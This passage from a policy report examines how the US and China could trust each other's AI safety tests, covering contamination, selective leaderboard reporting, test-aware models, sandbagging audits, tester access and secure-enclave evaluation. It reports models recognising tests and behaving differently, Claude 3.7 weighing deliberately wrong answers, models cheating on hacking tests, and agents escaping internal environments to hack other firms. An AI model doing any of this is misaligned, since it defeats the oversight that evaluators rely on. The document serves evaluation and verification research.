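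The benchmark also had errors that lowered scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark. Many of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the instructions never mentioned. A model that solved one of these may have seen the answer before.

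On a capability test, contamination would make a model look more capable, so a developer trying to stay under an agreement's capability ceiling would want to avoid it. On a safeguards test, a model trained on the published requests might refuse those and still answer similar ones. The score would not show whether the developer had trained on the requests deliberately or collected them by accident while gathering web pages, so an agreement that punished contamination would punish some honest developers.

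### Selective reporting

Developers can also mislead people by publishing only their best scores, even when those scores are accurate. Chatbot Arena was the most influential public ranking of chatbots in 2025. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

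Each score depends partly on luck, so the best score among several versions of a model will usually be too high, even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly objected that this gap was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score. But a company that can choose between two scores will keep the higher one, even if it is higher only by chance.

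The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. In their section on private testing, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in the opening summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. LMArena says the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new people vote.

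LMArena's figure is probably the better estimate of the benefit from luck alone. But real versions also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena considers it useful for companies to find their best version by entering several. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, because LMArena runs the ranking and several of Singh's team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

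In a separate dispute over Meta's entry, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison, a programmer, complained that LMArena's first social media reply to Singh and colleagues ignored the problem of companies choosing their best score.

Selective reporting would have a larger effect on a small safeguards test. In the bank-email example, a model gave usable help with 15% of 200 harmful requests, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If its developer ran the test 27 times, with new requests each time, and reported only the lowest rate, that rate would typically be about 10%. An agreement could require developers to report every official run, but it would be hard to stop them from practising in private.

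Governments also publish selectively. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an official research institute, released safety results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine as medium risk. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT has anonymised most of its reported results. The Network has also anonymised models, which may help persuade companies to take part. But a foreign government can't check a result without knowing which model was tested.

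### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently in an official test. From 2008 to 2015, the company sold them with software that detected the standard emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, worked with West Virginia University and used portable equipment to measure emissions during ordinary driving. The group's John German had expected diesel cars in the United States to be fairly clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Instead, the researchers found emissions of up to 35 times the American limit. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law. The following year, the European Commission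 required portable measurement to approve new types of car.

Volkswagen had already paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle a similar complaint about devices that switched off pollution controls. In the inspection model, a penalty that small would deter almost no cheating.

Road tests also showed that some cars without such software polluted much more than they had in the laboratory. A gap between test results and ordinary use is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove cheating.

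*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives other examples. Some smartphones run faster during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later update.

A foreign institute could come closest to a road test for AI by using a public model through an ordinary customer account. But even that might not show how the model normally behaves, because some models can themselves detect when they are being tested.

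### Models that recognise tests

People ask chatbots for help with spreadsheets and essays, while safety testers often invent scenarios in which an AI system learns of a plan to shut it down. Models can probably distinguish the two. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3.3 represents test prompts and real ones differently inside the model, and that it already represents existing safety tests as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between test and real prompts in all six models it studied. Given a random prompt of each kind, researchers could use this difference to tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

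Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that models from both countries sometimes recognised a safety test and adjusted their answers. The rates were 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1, 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and almost 80% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning.

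The British institute got a very different figure for Opus 4.5, which identified tests only 12.5% of the time when the institute asked it after each interaction whether it had been in a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report that the rate rose to 45.5% for the next version, Opus 4.6. Neo Research and the British institute used different scenarios and measures, so neither figure for Opus 4.5 shows how often the model recognises tests in general.

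The rate at which Opus 4.6 mentioned tests unprompted also fell, from 11.0% to 2.3%, even though the model had become better at identifying them. A tester who relied on the model's written reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away.

Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether tools that read a model's internal activity could detect when it recognises a test. They trained a model so that they would know when this happened, and tried three families of tools on it. None reliably identified those cases. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because it is easier to tell test prompts from real ones on average than to know whether a model noticed a particular test.

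Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

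Kovařík and colleagues show how much this could matter with a simple example. A company will release a programming model only if it passes all 1,000 tests. Before testing, the company thinks there is an even chance that the model would sabotage code. If a bad model misbehaved at random on 1% of tasks, its chance of passing every test would be about 1 in 23,000, so a pass would be excellent evidence that the model was good. But a bad model that recognised every test and behaved well in all of them would be certain to pass. In that case, the company would learn nothing from a pass and should still think there was an even chance of sabotage.

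Models can also inflate their scores. All five frontier models in a British study at least sometimes broke the rules of hacking tests, for example by taking forbidden shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If testers don't notice, the model will look better at hacking than it is.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

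A model that recognises a test of dangerous knowledge could also give wrong answers on purpose. Kovařík and colleagues quote Claude 3.7's written reasoning during a biology test, in a scenario where a score above 50% would block its release. The model first planned to get some answers wrong, but then decided that the scenario was probably a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers. A capability ceiling would give every tested model roughly the same reason to score low.

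A developer could also train a model to underperform. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied whether testers would notice. One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their true ability on certain tests. The other three did not underperform but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming.

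The testers spent 160 hours without retraining any of the models, and classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. They then had another 80 hours, with permission to retrain the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

The retraining was more successful than that result suggests. After training on a single correct example from the test, both underperforming models showed their full ability. But some honest models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that anyone had hidden a model's ability.

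An agreement could avoid that difficulty by applying the ceiling to the score after retraining. Inspectors would then not need to determine whether a low first score was deliberate. But they could not retrain a closed model without its developer's permission.

The experiment was small, and both underperforming models were built from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform for reasons of their own might be harder to correct than models people have trained to underperform. The tests also had clear right answers, and retraining might be less reliable for open-ended work, such as planning an experiment.

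### Public or secret questions

If the two governments published their test questions, developers could train their models on them, and American officials might suspect Chinese developers of doing so. If each government kept its own questions secret, the other could not check whether they were fair. Chinese officials, for example, might suspect that the American questions were unusually hard for Chinese models.

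Keeping SWE-bench Verified secret would have prevented much of the contamination but also made the errors harder for outsiders to find. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the benchmark, and they missed the flaws in at least 82 problems. A government's secret test could easily contain as many flawed problems, and the country that failed it could not point them out. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of evaluators, including private companies, that hide all or part of their methods. The problem would be worse between rival governments, because the evaluator might benefit from an unfair result.

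OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. This suits a company measuring its own progress, but a government would be less willing to accept another government's private test.

The two governments could publish the questions after using them. The side that failed could then check them for errors, although the questions would be of little use for another test. The governments could publish questions about email fraud, but probably not about pathogens. For sensitive checks on computing power, Daley suggests a panel of experts trusted by both countries, which would keep the methods confidential but publish its conclusions and how certain it was. Such a panel could also review test questions, if each government trusted the other's experts not to take the questions back to their own country.

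### Fresh questions, random selection and surprise tests

Writing fresh questions for each test prevents developers from training on the exact answers, but they can still train on similar questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with and without data from Chatbot Arena. The data raised the model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that the benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and uses an automated judge, so the gain may not apply to Chatbot Arena. However, a shared test suite might well have both of those features.

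New questions also make it harder to compare results over time. If a model's failure rate rises from 5% to 8%, its safeguards may have weakened or the new questions may be harder. Testers could repeat some old questions to find out, but developers might have seen those.

The two governments could each write half the questions. A developer might then get its own government's half in advance, but this would be fairly easy to notice if both countries' models took the whole test. The table gives invented failure rates.

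| | American questions | Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 2% | 14% |
| Chinese model | 15% | 3% |

Here each model does much better on its own country's questions, which suggests that both developers had advance access. A difference in difficulty wouldn't explain this, because if the Chinese questions were harder, both models would do worse on them. An innocent explanation is that each developer might know more about the kinds of fraud common at home, but this would be less plausible for hacking or chemistry. Scoring each model only on the other side's questions would solve the problem of leaks, but it would give each government a reason to write unfair questions.

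Random selection makes it harder to prepare for a particular test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data-protection measures, chosen at random, and detects a faulty measure 80% of the time when checking it. The auditor has a 32% chance (8/20 × 0.8) of catching one faulty measure in a single audit, and about a 69% chance (1 − 0.68³) of catching it over three yearly audits.

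In the first inspection example, a 32% chance of detection would be enough to deter a violation, but just short of the 35% needed when there were false alarms. The 69% chance assumes the fault stays in place for three years. A dangerous AI model might be obsolete by then, so inspectors would have to draw samples much more often. Inspectors also cannot randomly select a model that a government never declares.

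Unannounced retests would make it riskier for a company to weaken a model's safeguards after passing, and harder to submit a different model from the one in use. LMArena plans a similar check for companies that test more than ten versions at once. It will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in, which should remove most of the benefit of a lucky score.

Inspectors could run a surprise test on a public product through ordinary accounts. To test a model that only a company or a government uses, they would have to ask for access, which would reveal that a test was coming. Even if the company did not know about a test, the model might recognise it, and testers cannot yet reliably tell whether it did.

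## How much outside testers can find out

A safety test can give the wrong answer even when nobody cheats. Suppose an American developer submits the right model to a Chinese institute that wants an accurate result, and neither the developer nor the model deliberately lowers the model's performance. The institute may still have too little access or time to get the right answer, or its result may be out of date before the two governments have discussed it.

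### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, outsiders test the public product after its release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that a product's guardrails can hide what the model can do. Limits on how fast customers can send requests may also leave testers with too small a sample. Any danger the testers find is already present in a product on the market.

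With black-box access before release, testers can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. This is enough to find some weak safeguards. To measure capability, they also need the filters turned off and a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse, so that a score of 0 at least reflects a failed attempt.

Fine-tuning access lets testers train the model a little further on their own examples. This can bring out abilities that testers would miss with ordinary requests, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. Testers may also get log-probabilities, which are the model's probabilities for each possible next word. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, testers would need about 300,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, they could calculate the chance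 of that answer directly, but they would have to think of its wording first, and a model can word a harmful answer in countless ways.

Access to the parameters lets testers watch and alter what happens inside the model as it runs. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that question-and-answer tests had missed, and they consider black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors. Chinese experts would therefore need at least this much access to investigate the alleged backdoor in Claude. It might not be enough, since tools for reading a model's internal activity have also failed in experiments.

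Training records can help testers judge how far to trust a test score. If a developer shows that it removed most virology papers from the training data, and estimates how many got past its filter, a low score on a biology test becomes easier to believe. Testers who could search the data could also check it for their own test questions.

Giving testers deeper access to a model exposes more of the developer's secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and design, and access to the internals may let a tester reconstruct some of the parameters. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether to grant even that.

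An agreement should list exactly what the testers will receive, because the usual labels are ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues count access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests as a form of black-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with fine-tuning and training data. The term "grey-box" is even more ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for usage logs and system settings without any view of the internals. Two governments could therefore both promise grey-box access and mean very different things.

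In the forensics paper, the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident. Getting more than black-box access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. A foreign government that received a warning through the new US–China incident channel would be in a weaker position than the regulator, because it would have no legal power to demand the logs.

American and Chinese testers would also start with different levels of access. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers mainly lack the training records and logs, while Chinese testers of a closed American model start with the public product.

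Testers also need time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. Charnock and colleagues think testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on existing tests and can't rerun the ones that break. But the developer may change the model before a longer test ends.

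Developers can help outside testers by answering yes-or-no questions, which reveals almost no secrets. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR, an independent group that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. If the company is honest, such an answer is useful because it means the testers have not missed something the company already knows. It would be much less useful between rivals who suspect each other of lying.

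### Why a score is a minimum

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model breaks into a test network without using a leaked answer or a forbidden shortcut, it has shown that it can. But if it fails, someone with better instructions, better tools or more patience might still succeed with the same model.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the British institute measured how models perform when given far more tokens than usual. It tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, published tests typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question, and the institute allowed 5 million. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it raised the allowance from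 1 million to 10 million. When a model's working notes grew too long, the software had the model summarise them and continue. Each model made five separate runs at every task in which it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and five in which it did not.

Extra tokens raised scores substantially on both of these benchmarks and on a test of command-line work. They also raised scores in two sets of hacking data that the institute had collected earlier, with allowances of 50 million and 100 million tokens. Scores on the other two benchmarks, which covered programming and medicine, rose less, but scores on all five improved when models could submit more than one answer.

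With large token allowances, the newer models usually scored higher than the older ones, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A test with a small fixed allowance therefore understates progress by more with each generation. In an invented example, an old and a new model both solve 30% of hacking tasks with 1 million tokens, but with 50 million the old one solves 35% and the new one 60%. Under an agreement that relied only on the 1-million-token test, the two models would appear equally dangerous.

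The Network found in 2025 that doubling one model's allowance gained almost nothing, but that finding would have been a poor guide to setting an allowance for 2026.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against tokens used. The low end of the curve shows roughly what an amateur with little money could do, which matters for a promise about amateurs and pathogens. The high end is closer to what an intelligence agency could do, which matters for a promise about attacks on power grids. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the testers have not found the model's limit. If it has flattened, they are more likely to have found it, although a limit on time or on the number of steps can also flatten the curve.

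Telling the model whether its answer was right is more realistic in some tests than in others. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked. Someone trying to grow a pathogen does not learn right away whether each attempt has worked, so test scores obtained with such feedback could overstate the biological danger.

McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods that would work on any benchmark, and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can bring out of a model. A determined user could write special tools for one kind of attack or fine-tune the model for it.

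### What a clean record shows

The limits of safeguards and behaviour tests are easier to calculate. In the earlier example of a model that kept a rule in all 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was about 0.3%. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

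If testers see no failures in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To bring that bound down to one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses | Chance the test would have caught a 5% failure rate | Chance it would have caught a 0.1% failure rate |
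|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 | 64% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers sent 100 different requests ten times each, and the model always treated the same request the same way, their 1,000 trials would provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the upper bound would be 3%.

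The trials also have to be a random sample of real use. A bound of 0.3% applies to requests like those in the test, but a criminal will look for requests that work. This matters less for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because nobody is trying to cause them. Testers would still have to know what people normally ask agents to do, and usage logs are usually the best source.

### How quickly results age

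The British institute received two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026. The newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. The institute's first evaluation covered the older version, so it was soon out of date even though the model's name had not changed.

METR's research gives a rough idea of how fast AI capabilities are improving overall. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached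 time horizons of up to 27 hours.

At that pace, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they grow about threefold in six months and about tenfold in a year. Asia Society expects the US–China process to take at least a year or two. If the trend continued that long, horizons would be 10 to 100 times as long as they are now.

An unchanged model does not gain ability in this way, though better tools may bring out more of what it already has. But an agreement would mostly cover whatever models each country has at the time, so a test result would need an expiry date. For example, if the ceiling is 40 hours and the best model tested has a horizon of 10 hours, a successor should reach the ceiling after two doublings, in about 7 months.

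This estimate depends on how accurate the 10-hour figure is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The model in the example might therefore have a true horizon between about 4 and 23 hours, and its successors might reach the ceiling in as little as 3 months or as much as 11 or 12.

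Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to regular, so another tenfold rise from today's level would probably be a large step. METR mainly tests software, so it is unclear how far such a rise would carry over to biology.

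### Unreleased and modified models

Even an honest report on a public product leaves out what a company uses internally. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Tests of either company's public products would not have covered these agents in those internal environments.

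Outside testers can get inside access if the company agrees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it needed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers would have had good reason to want to see it.

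Chinese companies are among those other developers. If Anthropic would not let them read this evidence in an American group's report, it would be unlikely to show the evidence to a Chinese inspector. METR did, however, have the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. The same right might be useful between governments, since an inspector could at least warn people how much of the case they were taking on trust.

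Open-weight models raise the opposite problem, because everyone can get the tested model and its altered copies. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning tests especially valuable for models that users can modify. A tester can spend a few days training a copy on hacking examples to see how much better it gets. The result is again a minimum, because somebody else may have better examples or more computing power. Nobody can recall the copies if a new technique makes them dangerous a year later.

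An agreement would have to say who is responsible when someone retrains a released model to do harm. If a Chinese model passed every test and an American criminal later retrained it to attack hospitals, the Chinese government could fairly say that it had kept its promise about the model as released. American officials would probably answer that anyone could have predicted the retraining. A test that included fine-tuning would settle part of this argument in advance, because the model would have to pass even after foreseeable changes.

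### Secret testing and the distillation dispute

The United States now has a system for testing models before release, but China can't see how it works. The June 2026 executive order that created the classified hacking benchmark also called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The full 30 days, or about 21 business days, would just meet the European standard.

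The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but in practice companies have had less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 1 July because of concerns about their hacking ability. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time for capability assessments, then opened it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, 2026). Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in all but name.

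By August the White House had announced its framework for evaluating advanced models but decided not to publish it. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There may be good reasons for secrecy, as there are for the classified benchmark. But if an American official told a Chinese counterpart that a model had passed, the Chinese side would not know which tests it had taken or what score counted as a pass. The secrecy also complicates Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release, because American officials would have to decide how much of their own practice they were allowed to describe.

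China could run its own tests on American models once the models are public, but the dispute over distillation makes this awkward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines distillation as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026).

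Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

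Large-scale Chinese testing of American models could easily look like distillation, although this is an inference, not a reported event. A test with 10,000 requests, each repeated ten times, would produce 100,000 automated conversations on difficult subjects, and the testers would save every answer. A laboratory collecting training data would produce much the same traffic, so a company trying to stop copying might block the testers' accounts halfway through the test.

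Capability tests would probably arouse the most suspicion, because they produce long, correct solutions to hard problems, which make good training material. A safeguards test mostly produces refusals if the safeguards work. The testers could avoid suspicion by telling the company in advance which accounts they would use, but they would then lose the advantage of testing unannounced, as ordinary customers.

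### What imperfect tests can catch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts prepared with the support of over 30 countries and international organisations, warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources. It also notes that tests miss risks that arise when people use models for new purposes, because test conditions differ from real use. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, sees a growing consensus across jurisdictions that this gap exists and that governments should close it promptly.

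The gap can also make models look more capable than they are in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were converted from a different capability index, and the companies may define a task differently from METR, so the true discrepancy could be much smaller. Still, a hacking score shows a model's minimum ability only for work that resembles the test, and a real network has staff who may notice an intruder.

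Governments can still make some use of such tests, because most of these objections are about what a pass proves and matter much less when a model fails badly. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even short tests with basic methods can find obvious weaknesses. The report on AI safety likewise says that red teams find unexpected failures because they can adapt their attacks to the model they are testing.

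Testers also need far fewer requests to detect a large difference in failure rates than a small one. In CAISI's jailbreak test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests and the American reference models answered 8%. Ten randomly chosen requests would almost always be enough to tell apart two models with those rates. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from an 8% one would take about 1,000 requests to each model, and even then the test would miss the difference about one time in five.

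An agreement could therefore make modest use of a week of black-box testing by having each side report any released model that fails to refuse a large share of plainly dangerous requests. The company could then fix the fault, and the other side could check the fix with new requests. Neither government would have to accept a pass as proof that a model is safe.

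## Ways to make a test trustworthy to both sides

Engineers have built prototypes for checking which model was tested and for keeping its parameters and the test questions secret, but they have mostly tried them with friendly participants and on small or public models.

### A secure test, step by step

Suppose a Chinese institute wants to put 200 secret requests about pathogens to a closed American model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that would suit this case. It relies on a trusted execution environment, which encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change what happens inside. The steps below follow that design, except that both sides first approve the code, as in a 2024 pilot by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues (*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*).

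1. The company and the institute read and approve the program that will run the test. The company can't see the requests, but it can confirm that only a score will come out.
2. The chip starts the program, creates a pair of encryption keys and signs a statement of what it is running. Both sides check the signature.
3. The company encrypts its model and the institute encrypts its requests. Only the program inside the protected area can decrypt them.
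4. The program calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the model and another of the requests. It then runs the test and grades the answers.
5. The chip signs a statement linking both fingerprints to the score, and the program publishes it in a public log.
6. An inspector compares the model's fingerprint with that of the model the company's customers use.

The score reveals very little about the model. A number from 0 to 200 holds less than 8 bits of information, while even the small model in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype takes up about 32 billion bits. But a company that saw only its score could not tell which requests its model had failed, or object that a request was badly written.

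The last step is difficult because a fingerprint in a log doesn't show which model is running on the company's servers. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the company also run its public service in protected chips. Each answer would come with a signed statement linking it to the request, the model's fingerprint and the test score, which a Chinese tester could check with an ordinary account. The statement would also have to cover the company's filters, because switching off a separate filter doesn't change the model's fingerprint. This method wouldn't cover models that the company runs elsewhere for its own staff or for an army.

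### What the prototypes cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested their procedure on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that was compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The protected version produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. Most of the slowdown came from using general-purpose processors, which produced only 2.04 tokens a second even without protection.

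The protected test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the AI chip. The researchers' summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but their detailed figures show that this is for the unprotected processors. The researchers expected AI chips with built-in protection to reduce the cost of a protected test to as little as five times that of the AI chip.

The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, while the original scored 58.9%. If an agreement had set a ceiling of 55%, the compressed model would have passed and the original would have failed. The procedure can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but their scores are not interchangeable.

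Newer chips have largely removed the problem of speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with up to 397 billion parameters on Nvidia's B200 chips, with protection switched on and off. Protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1–3%, and standard software by 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they measured only its speed and assumed it was secure. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives similar figures for Nvidia's older H100 chips, with a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

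Agreeing on a test may now take longer than running it. In the 2024 pilot, staff from the British institute and Anthropic worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for secure computing. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and Trask and colleagues spent the rest agreeing on what to run. American and Chinese officials would presumably need much longer.

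OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later pilot that protected real secrets. The auditing organisation AVERI and then the Singapore institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The testers couldn't see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. "Frontier-class" is a generous description of the lightest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, but it was a commercial model whose parameters Google keeps secret. The test ran on Google's cloud, so the testers depended on the chips there to keep their prompts hidden from Google.

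The US government is also interested. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study how to test AI systems when the models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). The trade site Executive Gov reported the agreement in March 2026 (Collins, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*).

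### Mathematical proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the model's parameters secret. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the parameters without disclosing them, and then proves that the committed model gave the answer. Anyone can check the proof, so nobody has to trust a chipmaker. However, the developer normally sees the test questions because it runs the model.

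Such proofs are also very slow to produce, because the developer has to add cryptographic work to every step of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 1,000 times or more. It cites zkLLM, a system that takes about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. A test with 200 requests and ten tries at each would need 2,000 proofs, which would take about three weeks on one machine at that speed. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model ten times as large would take about seven months.

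Research on proving how a developer trained a model has used models of similar size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models from 0.125 billion to 13 billion parameters and calculates its proving times by timing individual operations and adding up the results.

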